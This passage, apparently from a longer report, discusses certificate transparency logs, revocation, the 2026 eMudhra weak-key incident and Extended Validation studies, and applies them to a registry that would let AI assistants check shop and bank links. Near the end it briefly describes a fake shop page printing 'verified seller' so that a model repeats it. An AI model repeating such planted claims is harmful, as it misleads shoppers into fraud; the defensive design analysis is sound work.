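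A later study by some members of that team partly supports him. In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) queried six services about 4,000 domains for 52 days in early 2020. Every service failed to return some of the certificates at least once, with the share ranging from 8.4% to 65.7% depending on the service. But SSLMate and crt.sh, a free search site, returned all of them at some point, so their gaps were delays or temporary errors.

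Delays in showing new certificates matter too, because an attacker may need a false certificate for only a few hours. SSLMate and Google took up to two days, crt.sh six, Censys 15, and the CA Entrust's service about 34.

The study also found 14 faults, some of which an attacker could have used. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, but browsers ignore case in domain names. Someone with a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" could have intercepted visits to Facebook, and the certificate would not have appeared in a search for www.facebook.com.

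These figures are at least six years old, and some of the services have since changed or closed, but Cloudflare's experience suggests that the problem remains. Sun and colleagues propose programs called watchers, which send the same queries to several monitors and report any differences. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (Dahlberg and Pulls, 2017) describes an extension to CT that would let subscribers verify their notifications instead of trusting the monitor.

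### A log for an assistant's registry

A registry of official addresses could use the same kind of log, but it would have to record every change and removal as well as every addition, with the reason and the name of whoever vouched. For Marlow Quay Bank, part of it might look like this:

| Date | Action | Organization | Domain | Vouched for by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Added | Marlow Quay Bank | marlowquay.example | Financial regulator | Matches the regulator's register |
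| June 9 | Added | Marlow Quay Bank | marlowquay-login.example | A domain registrar | Applicant controls the domain |
| June 10 | Removed | Marlow Quay Bank | marlowquay-login.example | Registry staff | Bank objected |

The registrar made a mistake with the June 9 entry by checking that the applicant held the domain but not that the applicant was the bank. An ordinary CT alert for marlowquay.example would have missed the criminal's certificate, because it names a different domain. The registry's log records the bank's name with the entry, so the bank could subscribe to that name and learn of the false entry the same day.

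An alert for the exact name would miss a criminal who applied as "Marlow Quay Investments". A monitor would also need to match similar names, which would cause more false alarms.

The log would be far smaller than CT's. Ten million entries of a kilobyte each come to 10 gigabytes, about a third of what a CT monitor had to download every day in 2018. Universities, journalists and shop associations could each keep a full copy, so an organization wouldn't have to depend on one company's search service. The assistant's maker could keep a copy too and check each entry on its own servers, so log operators would learn nothing about users' questions. This avoids the privacy problem that stops browsers from asking for proofs.

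Registry alerts would also be rarer than certificate alerts. From March 2029 a certificate may last no more than 47 days, so a bank with 100 certificates will need nearly 800 new ones a year. It might add or change a domain in the registry only a few times a year, so someone could read each alert.

Alerts would do little for organizations that don't subscribe, which probably includes most small shops. The registry could automatically subscribe every organization that enrolls, but a credit union that has never enrolled would get no warning if a criminal enrolled in its name. To warn the credit union, the registry would have to find its contact details elsewhere, such as in a regulator's register, and write to it before accepting the first entry.

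CT lets a certificate work as soon as it has its timestamps. A stricter registry could keep new entries out of answers for, say, three days after they appear in the log. In the example, the bank's objection would have arrived before any customer saw the false link. The wait would have to be longer than the slowest monitor's delay, and a newly opened shop's links would be missing for those three days. Waiting wouldn't have helped in the Fina case, because for more than 18 months nobody at Cloudflare was looking.

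All this works only if the assistant refuses entries that aren't in the log. Like a browser, it could require timestamps from two log operators, neither of them the assistant's own maker. It would also need to check that the entry is still current. A proof of inclusion for the June 9 entry would remain valid after June 10, because a log never deletes anything.

Outsiders can test whether a browser enforces CT, as Treitz did, because the browser runs on their own computers. An assistant runs on its maker's servers, so outsiders can't see which checks it makes. But they can look up each link the assistant marks as verified, and if one isn't in the log, they have evidence that the maker broke its own rule.

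### Rankings and personalized answers

If two shops sell the same boots and both are in the registry, the log has an entry for each. It doesn't record that the assistant recommends one of them 95 times out of 100, or that this shop pays the assistant's maker a commission. The maker could also keep a private list of sites to avoid, so that a registered shop disappears from the assistant's answers with no removal recorded in the log.

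If the log recorded when each shop applied as well as when the registry admitted it, anyone could check whether the registry favored shops in the commission program by admitting them faster. Some companies would dislike having their applications made public, because an application can reveal a new brand before its launch.

Researchers studying rankings have to ask the assistant questions and count the results, as Podqi did with its 151 brands. These results show only what test accounts receive. An assistant may tailor its answers to a person's location, earlier conversations or past purchases, and a shopper steered to the more expensive shop can't know what someone else would have seen.

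## Withdrawing an entry or an authority

In the Marlow Quay example, the registry's staff removed the criminal's domain on June 10. An assistant still using its June 9 copy of the registry would keep giving the bank's customers that address.

Certificate authorities (CAs) have had the same problem since the 1990s. A CA can revoke a certificate (declare it invalid before it expires), but this protects people only if their software finds out and acts on it. For many years, most software did not reliably do either.

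### Checks that browsers skipped

At first each CA published a signed list of the certificates it had revoked, and browsers were supposed to download it. The lists grew long, and a browser could keep using an old copy for days.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) let browsers check a single certificate instead of downloading a list of revoked ones. When a browser reached a site, it sent the certificate's serial number to a server run by the certificate authority (CA), which replied "good" or "revoked". This slowed page loading and gave the CA a record of which sites people visited.

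Most browsers loaded the page anyway if the CA didn't reply, and Zeltser describes browsers of the time as treating revocation as advisory. But a criminal with a stolen key for a bank's certificate can use it only by intercepting the customer's traffic, and anyone who can do that can also block the browser's request to the CA. The check could therefore fail in the attacks it was meant to stop.

The strict alternative was to refuse any page when no reply came. If a CA's server were available 99.9% of the time, all its customers' sites would then be unreachable for almost nine hours a year. An attacker could also take them all offline by flooding that one server.

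In a later version of OCSP, called stapling, the website itself fetches the CA's signed reply and sends it with its certificate. A criminal's server can leave the reply out. A certificate can carry an instruction to reject it when the reply is missing, but few site owners asked for that instruction because a fault could then take down their own site. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service in August 2025.

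### Pushed lists and shorter lifetimes

Browser makers now collect revocations themselves and send them to every copy of the browser. Chrome's list, CRLSets, holds a selection of revocations that Google can add to in an emergency. Firefox has one list for intermediate certificates, OneCRL, and another for ordinary certificates, CRLite, which is compressed into a file small enough to store on the user's computer. The browser looks up each certificate locally, so it sends no query that an attacker could block.

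Pushed lists still depend on somebody noticing the problem, and most software other than browsers doesn't receive them. Shorter certificate lifetimes help in both cases, because nearly all software rejects an expired certificate. If someone steals a site's key at a random point in the certificate's life, half of that life remains on average. The CA/Browser Forum is cutting the maximum lifetime in steps.

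| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left to a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days | about 24 days |

The same rules limit how long a CA may rely on an earlier check that the customer controls the domain. That limit was 398 days and will fall to 10 in March 2029. Someone who sold a domain the day after the check could once have held working certificates for it for almost 800 days. The maximum will then be about 57 days.

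Feisty Duck, a newsletter on web encryption, says automation is the only way for site owners to cope with 47-day certificates, but warns that a company must first find every place where it uses a certificate.

Short lifetimes for site certificates don't help when the stolen key belongs to a CA. Intermediate certificates can last for many years, and whoever has the key to one can keep issuing new site certificates.

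### Eight keys that anyone could work out

In April 2025, eMudhra created eight weak intermediate certificates, six for websites and two for signing software. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) explains what was wrong with them.

In this type of encryption, a private key is a number, d, and the public key is d × G, where G is a fixed point on a curve that everyone uses. The multiplication means adding d copies of G together. Computing the public key from d is easy, but recovering d from the public key is impractical as long as d is a random 384-bit number, which has roughly 10¹¹⁵ possible values.

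Each of eMudhra's eight private keys consisted of 47 zero bytes followed by a single byte, so the keys were just the numbers 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Anyone can recover such a key by computing 1 × G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until the result matches the public key in the certificate, which takes at most 255 steps. Helme recovered all eight on his laptop in less than a second. The certificates had passed every format check because a public key made from the number 4 is valid.

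eMudhra blamed a flaw in one step of its key ceremony, and two independent audits missed it, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*.

In May 2025 Sectigo added its own signature to all eight intermediates. On June 3 it sent eMudhra an early warning by email that the signatures on the revocation lists of six eMudhra intermediates were failing. eMudhra's mail system quarantined the message by mistake, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2025). eMudhra then found that it had signed the lists with the wrong key configuration.

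The six were probably the weak website intermediates. The number matches, and the tracker's entry on the 2026 case, which naveen.ml handles for eMudhra, links to the 2025 case. If so, somebody was investigating a fault in these keys 501 days before the discovery.

On Saturday, October 17, 2026, a researcher named Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here" with each of the eight private keys and sent the signatures to the browser makers. They could check the signatures against the public certificates, which let him prove he had the keys without sending them. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) gives 18:05 UTC as the time the report arrived. Chrome blocked the keys that evening, and Firefox did so a few hours later. Apple and Microsoft followed within three days, and Mozilla made the case public on October 20. eMudhra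 revoked its certificates within 14 hours.

Sectigo's signatures complicated the repair because each key was now in two certificates, one signed by eMudhra and one by Sectigo, leaving 16 certificates to block. Dropping eMudhra's root wasn't enough, and dropping Sectigo's as well would have cut off legitimate sites that relied on it. Google instead blocked the keys themselves, which covered every certificate containing them and didn't require users to update or restart Chrome.

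People using Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari were probably safe even before October 17, because these browsers require certificates to be publicly logged and the logs held none issued under these intermediates.

On October 22 eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the worldwide market for website certificates. According to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026), the company said the business brought in about 1% of its revenue and had become too costly to run as the rules grew. eMudhra's chairman also blamed social media for the scrutiny. India's technology ministry complained of "fear mongering", although the country's computer emergency team had warned that attackers could impersonate websites and pass off malware as software from a trusted publisher.

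eMudhra maintained that the incident had led to no compromise or data breach. Nobody can confirm this for software that doesn't require logging, because a forged certificate used there would leave no public trace.

The compromise extended beyond the first eight keys, and on November 7 eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates that it had earlier declared unaffected. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) reports that a script had exposed their private keys in a computer's ordinary memory during a transfer to tamper-resistant hardware.

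By then Google had removed the root above the weak keys, but eMudhra had a second root in Chrome. Google said in the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* that eMudhra's answers hadn't convinced it that the risk was limited to the known weak keys. Chrome stopped accepting certificates under the second root if their first log timestamp was later than November 16, but continued to accept older ones. Firefox's code used the same cutoff date, and Microsoft scheduled the root's removal from Edge for that day, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026).

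### Software outside the browser

Many other programs make encrypted connections, including curl, a command-line tool for downloading files, and programs written in Python, Node or Go. Helme explains that by default most of them trust a list of roots stored on disk, don't check whether a certificate has been revoked, and don't require public logging. eMudhra's and Sectigo's revocations and the lists that browser makers pushed out therefore had no effect on these programs, which needed new versions instead.

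The maintainers of the main root lists and languages responded quickly. They heard privately on October 19, and certifi, Python's standard root list, had a fix dated the same day. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, a site that tracked the repairs, listed fixed versions of curl's root list, Go, Node and most Linux systems, while FreeBSD's fix was still pending.

A fix then has to reach every program that needs it. A Go program contains the code it was built with, so its developer has to rebuild it. A container image, which packages a program with the system files it needs, keeps the root list from the day it was made. Brian Fox of the software security company Sonatype told Greig that most organizations have no inventory of where these lists are. eMudhra's intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040, so a forgotten container could accept forged certificates for another 13 years.

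Apple's block did not apply to curl, git, python3 and other command-line tools on Macs because they use a separate file of root certificates, according to an Apple notice quoted in a blog post also titled *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*. Apple's second fix, in updates on November 9, corrected that file.

Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026), published on October 30, looked for attempted attacks and systems that were still unpatched. An automated news summary, AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), gives about 22,000 as the total for one week. These were connection attempts, not attackers, and some may have been researchers' tests.

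AI assistants can share this weakness. An assistant that opens web pages may use one of these libraries on its maker's servers, and a coding agent may run curl, git or Python's package installer on the user's own computer or in a container. It isn't publicly known whether any major assistant accepted the weak keys. An attacker would also have had to intercept the connection, which is much harder between two data centers than on a café's Wi-Fi. A coding agent on a laptop using that Wi-Fi would have been as vulnerable as the tools it ran.

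An assistant's link check could also be affected if it downloaded the registry through an unpatched library, because someone who controlled the connection could replace the file. The registry can prevent this by signing the file with its own key and having the assistant check the signature separately.

### Adding up the exposure

The time during which a bad key or entry can do harm has three parts:

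exposure = detection + decision + distribution.

Detection runs from the mistake until somebody reports it, decision runs from the report until someone orders a block, and distribution runs from the order until the block reaches the user's software. For eMudhra, detection took between 535 and 564 days, depending on which day in April 2025 the company made the keys. The vendors' dates give the combined time for decision and distribution.

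| Software | Block or fix | Days after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Firefox | October 17 | Less than 1 |
| Apple devices | October 19 | 2 |
| Microsoft platforms | October 20 | 3 |
| Python's root list | October 19 | 2, plus each project's own update |
| Command-line tools on Macs | November 9 | 23, plus the user's own update |
| Containers that nobody updates | None | Up to about 13 years |

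For the Mac tools, detection took about 96% of the total time. Testing by eMudhra when Sectigo wrote in June 2025 would have saved about 500 days, compared with 23 days for an instant fix from Apple.

But the days after the announcement are far more dangerous than the days before it. Before October 17 an attacker had to think of trying tiny numbers, and by October 20 anyone could read them on a blog. That is a good reason to warn the people who distribute fixes before telling the public. The browser makers had three days' notice, and the maintainers of other root lists had one.

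The decision was quick here because Wayne's signatures left nothing to dispute. It can take longer when a CA consults its customer. CAs have to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that its key is compromised, but eMudhra missed this deadline in an earlier case involving four of a customer's certificates. According to naveen.ml, in *emSign PKI Services*, eMudhra blamed a failure in its own process and, to a lesser extent, the customer's slow response.

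A registry of official addresses could shorten the time it takes to detect a false entry, decide to withdraw it and distribute the withdrawal. Organizations could use its public log to detect false entries. Staff could suspend an entry as soon as they see good evidence of fraud and hear the holder's side afterwards. Each copy of the registry could expire after, say, 24 hours, so a shopping agent in a television that no longer received updates would lose its "verified" marks after a day instead of using an old list for years. If the registry went offline for longer than a day, assistants would have to show links as unchecked, since blocking them all would repeat the harm of Germany's .de outage.

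### Entries that go stale

An entry can become wrong without anybody making a mistake or breaking in. A company may close, merge, change its name or let its domain lapse. A stranger usually has to wait several weeks to buy a lapsed domain.

A registry that confirmed its entries once a year would leave such an entry in place for six months on average. Weekly checks would cut this to between three and four days, and would usually catch a lapsed domain before anyone else could take it. Software can do most of this checking. If a domain lapses and somebody registers it again, its registration date changes. If the holder sells it directly, the date stays the same and only the registrar or the name servers may change. Honest companies change those too, so the registry should ask the holder about such a change rather than remove the entry automatically.

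Closed shops are harder to deal with. In 2026 ChatGPT's results included cloned shops of closed retailers, such as the British shoe chain Russell & Bromley. Closed retailers suit scammers because the name is familiar, shoppers may expect clearance prices, and the real company may no longer have staff to look for fakes and report them.

Deleting the retailer's entry would make this worse, because the assistant would find no record for the brand and treat the clone like any small shop that has never enrolled. Keeping the entry and marking it as closed, with a date and the name of the brand's current owner, would be better. The assistant could then tell the shopper that the chain has shut and that a site selling under its name is suspect. If a new owner reopened the shop on a different domain, the owner would have to prove that they had bought the brand, and the retailer's administrators could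 vouch for the sale.

### The copies an assistant has to correct

Correcting the registry doesn't correct everything an assistant draws on. A wrong address can survive in several other places.

| Copy | How the wrong address survives | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's copy of the registry | It hasn't fetched the latest version | An expiry time on each copy |
| Search index | The fake page still ranks, or other pages still link to it | Removing the page and crawling the linking pages again |
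| Stored pages and answers | Software reuses an old result to save time | Deleting every stored item that contains the address |
| Earlier conversations and saved notes | The assistant reads its own old answer back | Checking addresses again each time it uses them |
| The trained model | The old address appears throughout the training text | Mostly a later model, and not reliably then |

The trained model is the hardest copy to correct. Developers can't find and delete one address in it as they would in a database, and a shop that traded under one domain for twenty years may appear thousands of times in its training data. A retrained model would still learn the old address from old pages. The practical remedy is to check the addresses the model produces against the current registry before the user sees them.

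Even that check doesn't cover code. If an assistant put an address into a program last year, the program will keep using it whatever happens to the registry. The assistant's maker could warn users who were given an address that later proved malicious, but it would have to keep and search users' conversations, which some wouldn't want.

### Getting back onto the list

A system that can remove a criminal quickly can also remove an honest shop quickly by mistake. According to *eMudhra emSign PKI Services*, on naveen.ml, eMudhra found in January 2025 that a misconfigured system had mistakenly revoked certificates for 311 domains. A site owner can replace a revoked certificate within minutes, from a different CA if necessary. But if assistants used only one registry, a shop dropped from it could not switch to another.

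Criminals and competitors could also abuse the removal process by filing false complaints. Suppose a shop earns €10,000 a day and a fifth of its sales come through assistants. Suspending its entry for a five-day review would cost it €10,000 in sales, and a rival could cause that loss with one convincing email. The registry should therefore require evidence for complaints, and its log should show who made them, at least to the registry's staff.

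A workable appeal might go like this:

1. The registry tells the organization at once, through contact details it collected at enrollment, which entry it has suspended and why. It doesn't rely only on email to the suspended domain, which an attacker may control.
2. The organization proves that it still controls the domain, by the same kind of test a CA uses, and whoever vouched for it confirms that the organization hasn't changed.
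3. If the site was hacked, the organization shows that it has removed the attacker's pages.
4. Someone other than the person who suspended the entry decides, within a fixed time such as one working day.
5. The registry restores the entry, records the reason in the log, and sends the correction to everyone who received the suspension.

The last step is easy to get wrong because blocklists and security companies may have copied the suspension into their own records, so other software could still block the shop after it is back in the registry. Each suspension notice should carry a number that the correction can cite, so that those who copied the suspension can find and undo their entries.

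An organization that vouches for others can't return so quickly. A CA that lost its place has to go through the full application again, and a registry would have similar reasons for caution. The registry would also have to decide what to do with the shops the organization had vouched for. If the organization had been careless but nobody had stolen its key, the registry could do as Chrome did with eMudhra's second root and keep the existing shops listed, perhaps for a few months while the shops found another voucher.

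## Showing the result, or acting on it: Extended Validation certificates

Once an assistant has looked up a link in a registry, its maker has to decide what the user sees. The assistant could put a "verified" badge beside links that pass, interrupt the user with a warning about links that fail, or leave failing links out without comment. Browser makers tried a badge from 2007 to 2019 with Extended Validation (EV) certificates, and researchers found that it hardly changed what people did.

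### The company's name in the address bar

A basic certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain. Certificate authorities issue an Extended Validation (EV) certificate only after confirming that the applicant is a genuine legal entity with a physical presence, according to The Register's *Google to bury indicator for Extended Validation certs in Chrome* (2019). *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) reports that individuals, sole proprietors and general partnerships could not get one at that time.

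Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green for sites with EV certificates, and Chrome and Firefox later put the company's name and country beside the address. A customer of the imaginary Marlow Quay Bank would have seen something like "Marlow Quay Bank plc [GB]" next to login.marlowquay.example. The criminal with marlowquay-login.example could get a basic certificate and the padlock that came with it, but no CA should have given him an EV certificate in the bank's name. The designers hoped customers would notice the missing name and leave.

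Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, explain that the CA/Browser Forum's guidelines intend EV certificates mainly to tell users which legal entity they are dealing with, and also to help fight phishing. Under the guidelines, an EV certificate doesn't guarantee that the entity is honest or that its site is safe.

### Bank customers and missing signs

The plan depended on people noticing when something was missing. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) tested this in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* with 67 customers of one bank. Each person sat alone at a laptop in a Harvard classroom building and did online banking tasks, such as looking up the date of their last statement. The recruiting flyers offered $25 and didn't mention security. Twenty-eight participants used their own accounts, and 39 played an invented customer.

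Software on the laptop changed what the browser displayed while keeping the real connection to the bank encrypted. The signs of an attack grew more obvious with each login. First, the "https" and the lock disappeared. Next, the picture that the customer had chosen, which the bank normally displayed above the password box, disappeared too. The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without that picture, but a notice said that the bank was upgrading the feature. Finally, a full-page warning about the site's certificate advised the customer to close the page.

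| Sign of an attack | Entered the password anyway | Of those using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No "https" or lock | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Personal picture missing | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The totals shrink because the team left out people whose behavior it couldn't confirm.

In *So please tell me. Why is my solution wrong?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Peter calls this the "Simon Says problem", after the children's game in which players must ignore any order that doesn't begin with "Simon says". An attacker can leave out the picture, which works nearly as well as forging it.

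Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, object to the classroom setting and the reliance on students, who made up 91% of the sample. The most cautious people may also have stayed out of the study, since three refused to sign the consent form over privacy concerns. Even if all three had been in the own-account group and had refused to log in without the picture, 23 of 28 people (82%) would still have entered their passwords.

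The participants who used their own accounts behaved more carefully than those who played a role. Only 36% of them continued past the warning page, compared with 63% of the role players. The signs always came in the same order, so some people may have heeded the warning partly because the earlier signs had made them suspicious.

### Testing the green bar

Jackson and colleagues tested EV in September 2006. They asked 27 people to judge whether 12 sites presented as PayPal or Bank of the West were genuine. One group read Internet Explorer's help page about the green bar and then saw the bar on the real sites, another saw the bar without explanation, and a control group never saw it.

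The green bar didn't help participants spot fakes. They accepted 48% of the fakes on lookalike domains such as bankofthevvest.com, which uses two v's in place of a w, and 63% of those that showed an imitation browser window, with an address bar and lock, inside the page. When asked afterwards what they had relied on, nobody in the untrained EV group mentioned the color of the address bar.

Reading the help page made people more likely to accept both real and fake sites. The page also described the browser's phishing warnings, and several readers expected a warning on every fake site, so they assumed that sites without one were safe. An assistant that warns about some bad links could likewise lead people to assume it has checked the links it doesn't flag.

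With about nine people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large benefit. But the participants knew they were supposed to find fakes, so people going about their business would probably have done worse.

Thompson and colleagues, who worked at Google, had a far larger sample. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from 1% of users of its main version and kept it for another 1%. Each group contained millions of installations.

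| Behavior on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits that ended with closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Forms submitted, relative to page visits | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved card details accepted when Chrome offered them | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page visits on which the user opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. People clicked on the name, perhaps by accident or out of curiosity, but this didn't affect whether they stayed or typed in their details. The team also analysed the 20 most visited EV sites separately. On one of them, users who weren't shown the name made an average of 14.3 visits instead of 18.6, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

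Hiding the name on a genuine site shows customers what they would see on a perfect copy. The experiment couldn't show whether the missing name would have helped people already suspicious of an odd address, or whether some of them typed a false password. Google's designers already wanted Chrome to stop displaying marks of approval, so the company had an interest in the result. But the groups were so large that even a small change in the measured behavior would have been hard to miss.

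The team then used surveys to test fakes it couldn't show to real Chrome users. About 1,240 people in the United States and Britain saw a PayPal or HSBC login page, some with the wrong country, such as Mexico or Russia, beside the company's name. Seeing the wrong country didn't significantly change people's willingness to log in. In another survey, 1,180 Americans saw a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, whose registrable domain is tinyurl.com. Asked which site it was, 85% said Google. The researchers tried six other ways of displaying the address to draw attention to the real domain, but none significantly changed how comfortable people were with logging in.

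### An accurate certificate for "Stripe, Inc"

Even someone who read the name could have been misled. In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. Most people who see that name think of the payments company, which is incorporated in Delaware. According to Carroll's account, quoted in *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018), he paid $100 for the company and $77 for an EV certificate, spent less than an hour of his own time, and had the certificate about 48 hours after incorporating.

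Nobody had lied to the CA. Each US state runs its own company registrar, as *Final part of phishing with EV* explains, so incorporating in Delaware doesn't stop anybody from using the same name in Kentucky. At the time, Safari replaced the web address with the company's name, according to Carroll, quoted in Willison's *12th December 2017* (2017). A criminal who copied Carroll's method would therefore not have needed a convincing domain. Thompson and colleagues mention another researcher who got an EV certificate for a company named "Identity Verified".

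The CA, Comodo, revoked Carroll's certificate in March 2018 and then decided this was wrong. Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate* (2018) explains that an employee had applied a rule against misleading certificates, partly because Carroll had posted pictures of the real Stripe site beside his own imitation. Comodo's senior managers concluded that he had made no known attempt to deceive anyone, apologized and offered him a new certificate.

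Another CA issued the Kentucky company a certificate, which left Hardeman (2018), a member of Mozilla's security forum, "aghast". Ryan Sleevi, who works on browser security, replied there that the certificate fully complied with the EV rules.

A registry for assistants could mislead users in the same way, with accurate information. If someone incorporated a second Marlow Quay Bank in another country, a search by legal name would return both. Each entry would therefore need the place of registration and, for a bank, the license number. The assistant could then ask the user which bank they meant, whereas the browser showed a name and left the user to work out which company it belonged to.

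The opposite problem is a genuine site with an unfamiliar legal name. The EV certificate for the personal finance site mint.com named its owner, Intuit Inc., and a careful customer might have taken the mismatch for a sign of fraud.

### Browsers remove the name and the lock

Safari stopped showing the company's name in 2018. Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals* gave the dates as September 10, 2019, for Chrome 77 and October 22 for Firefox 70, which moved the name into a panel that opens when the user clicks the lock. The Chromium project, which develops the code behind Chrome, said the display didn't protect users as intended, took up space and could show confusing names. It conceded that no single study proved an EV display could never work. In *Move EV cert UI out of URL Bar*, on Mozilla's bug tracker, a contributor called hanno argued that browsers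 should treat security as normal and mark only what is insecure.

Chrome replaced the lock icon with a settings icon in version 117, scheduled for September 2023. The lock meant only that nobody could read or alter the traffic between the browser and the site. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) gives two main reasons for the change. More than 95% of the pages Chrome loaded on Windows used an encrypted connection, so the lock no longer set a site apart, and nearly all phishing sites displayed it too.

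Many people had misunderstood the lock. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022), a survey of 1,880 people for Google, found that only 11% knew exactly what the lock meant and read nothing more into it. About half thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe.

Their survey also contains the best evidence that a missing mark can matter. Participants imagined ordering plants from a shop they had never used and looked at its page for signs that it was safe. When the lock was there, 44% mentioned it. When the browser showed no icon, 26% mentioned that the lock was missing. Only 17% of those who did would have ordered, compared with 61% of the others. The figures imply that about 78% of people would have ordered with the lock and about 50% without any icon.

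That is a large effect, but the survey had prompted people to consider whether the shop was safe, and Schechter's bank customers had no such prompt. A page without the lock also looked unusual because nearly every site had one, unlike the company name in the address bar, which most honest sites never had.

### The certificate authorities' defense

CAs argued that criminals rarely used EV certificates. Sectigo's *New Research on EV SSL Security from Georgia Tech* describes a comparison of 2.6 million domains that had held EV certificates since 2010 with lists of domains linked to malware, blocklists and underground markets. The chance that an EV certificate belonged to a bad domain was less than 0.013%, according to *Study finds 99 percent probability that websites with company branded address bars*, also from Sectigo, which sells EV certificates. The summary of its podcast episode *Root Causes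 32* (2019) cites research from two universities as showing that sites with EV certificates are much less likely to engage in crimes such as malware and phishing.

Suppose that the CAs were completely right and no phishing page ever had an EV certificate, and that 5% of honest links led to sites with one. A link with the mark would certainly be honest. But 95% of honest links would lack the mark too, so its absence would be almost no evidence that a link was malicious. If 0.28% of all links were malicious, as in Netcraft's 2026 test of AI assistants, 0.29% of links without the mark would be malicious.

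A missing mark is informative only to someone who knows that the site normally has one. A customer who remembers that Marlow Quay's login page always shows the bank's name can conclude that a page without it is almost certainly a fake. The bank customers in Schechter's study knew to expect their own picture, because the bank had shown it to them at an earlier login, but nearly all of them logged in when it was missing.

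An assistant can compare each link with the bank's declared domains, so users don't have to remember or notice anything.

Criminals may also have left EV alone because people didn't rely on the mark, so it wasn't worth paying for. In *Extended Validation in the Dark Web*, Maimon, Wu and colleagues investigated the sale of EV certificates on darknet markets, so some were apparently available. A registry whose badge influenced shoppers would attract more fraudulent applications than EV did.

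The European Union is about to test this again, because from January 2027 browsers must display the company identity in its state-supervised certificates.

### Warnings and habit

Warnings that interrupt people have worked better than marks they can overlook. In the experiment by Jackson and colleagues, lookalike domains fooled 48% of people without a warning and 11% when the browser showed a yellow "suspicious" warning. Part of that difference may have come from the sites, because the warning appeared on imitations of PayPal and not of Bank of the West. When the browser took people away from a site on its phishing blocklist, nobody judged that site genuine.

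Warnings worked less well when people wanted to get something done. Eight of the 22 bank customers using their own accounts entered their passwords after a full-page warning. Stebila (2010) cites a study in which around 30% of users ignored warnings about expired certificates. Thompson and colleagues note that people click through warnings less often in ordinary browsing than in laboratories, and that better wording and design have reduced the rate further. They recommend active warnings when a site's identity looks suspicious, such as when its domain closely resembles a popular one.

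Warnings lose their effect with repetition, which psychologists call habituation. A person who reads a warning and finds that the site was harmless reads the next one less carefully, and after enough false alarms clicks "continue" out of habit. Schechter and colleagues pointed out that very few of their participants had seen Internet Explorer's new warning page before, and that people might become complacent once it was common. OpenAI made a similar argument when it explained why its warning dialog doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites.

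An assistant that flagged every link missing from a list with 95% coverage would quickly cause this, because nearly all its warnings would be false.

### A badge, a dialog or a missing link

This calculation uses the better list from the earlier one, which covers 99.9% of good links and flags 58 bad links and 21 good ones among Netcraft's 20,706. It assumes that users open every link unless something stops them. The rates for the badge and the new warning come from Schechter's experiment, where 3% of people reacted to the missing picture and 36% of those using their own accounts continued past the warning. The rate for a familiar warning is a guess.

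| What the assistant does | Bad links opened, of 58 | Good links avoided, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the badge, and 3% of users react | 56 | 1 |
| Shows a new warning, and 36% continue | 21 | 13 |
| Shows a familiar warning, and 90% continue | 52 | 2 |
| Drops the link | 0 | 21 |

Dropping links protects users best, and with this list it removes only 21 good links in more than 20,000. With a 95% list it would remove 1,032. It also does harm that the table leaves out, because a shop and the customer who would have bought from it may never find out that the link was dropped. If the assistant said that it had withheld a link and why, the customer could object and the shop could appeal.

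For an enrolled organization, the assistant could replace the bad link with the right one. If a web search brings up marlowquay-login.example, the assistant can give the user the bank's declared login page, which is what the user asked for, so the user has no reason to click past anything. The assistant could then keep warning dialogs for the rare case in which a user insists on an address that conflicts with a declared one. Links to organizations that haven't enrolled would appear without a badge or a warning.

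A badge might still help someone compare two unfamiliar shops, but many people would read too much into it, as they did with the lock. "Domain confirmed by the company" is a narrower claim than "verified" and harder to mistake for a recommendation. The assistant's software would also have to display the badge outside the model's text. Otherwise a fake shop could put "verified seller" on its page and the model might repeat it, just as Jackson's fake browser windows displayed their own lock.

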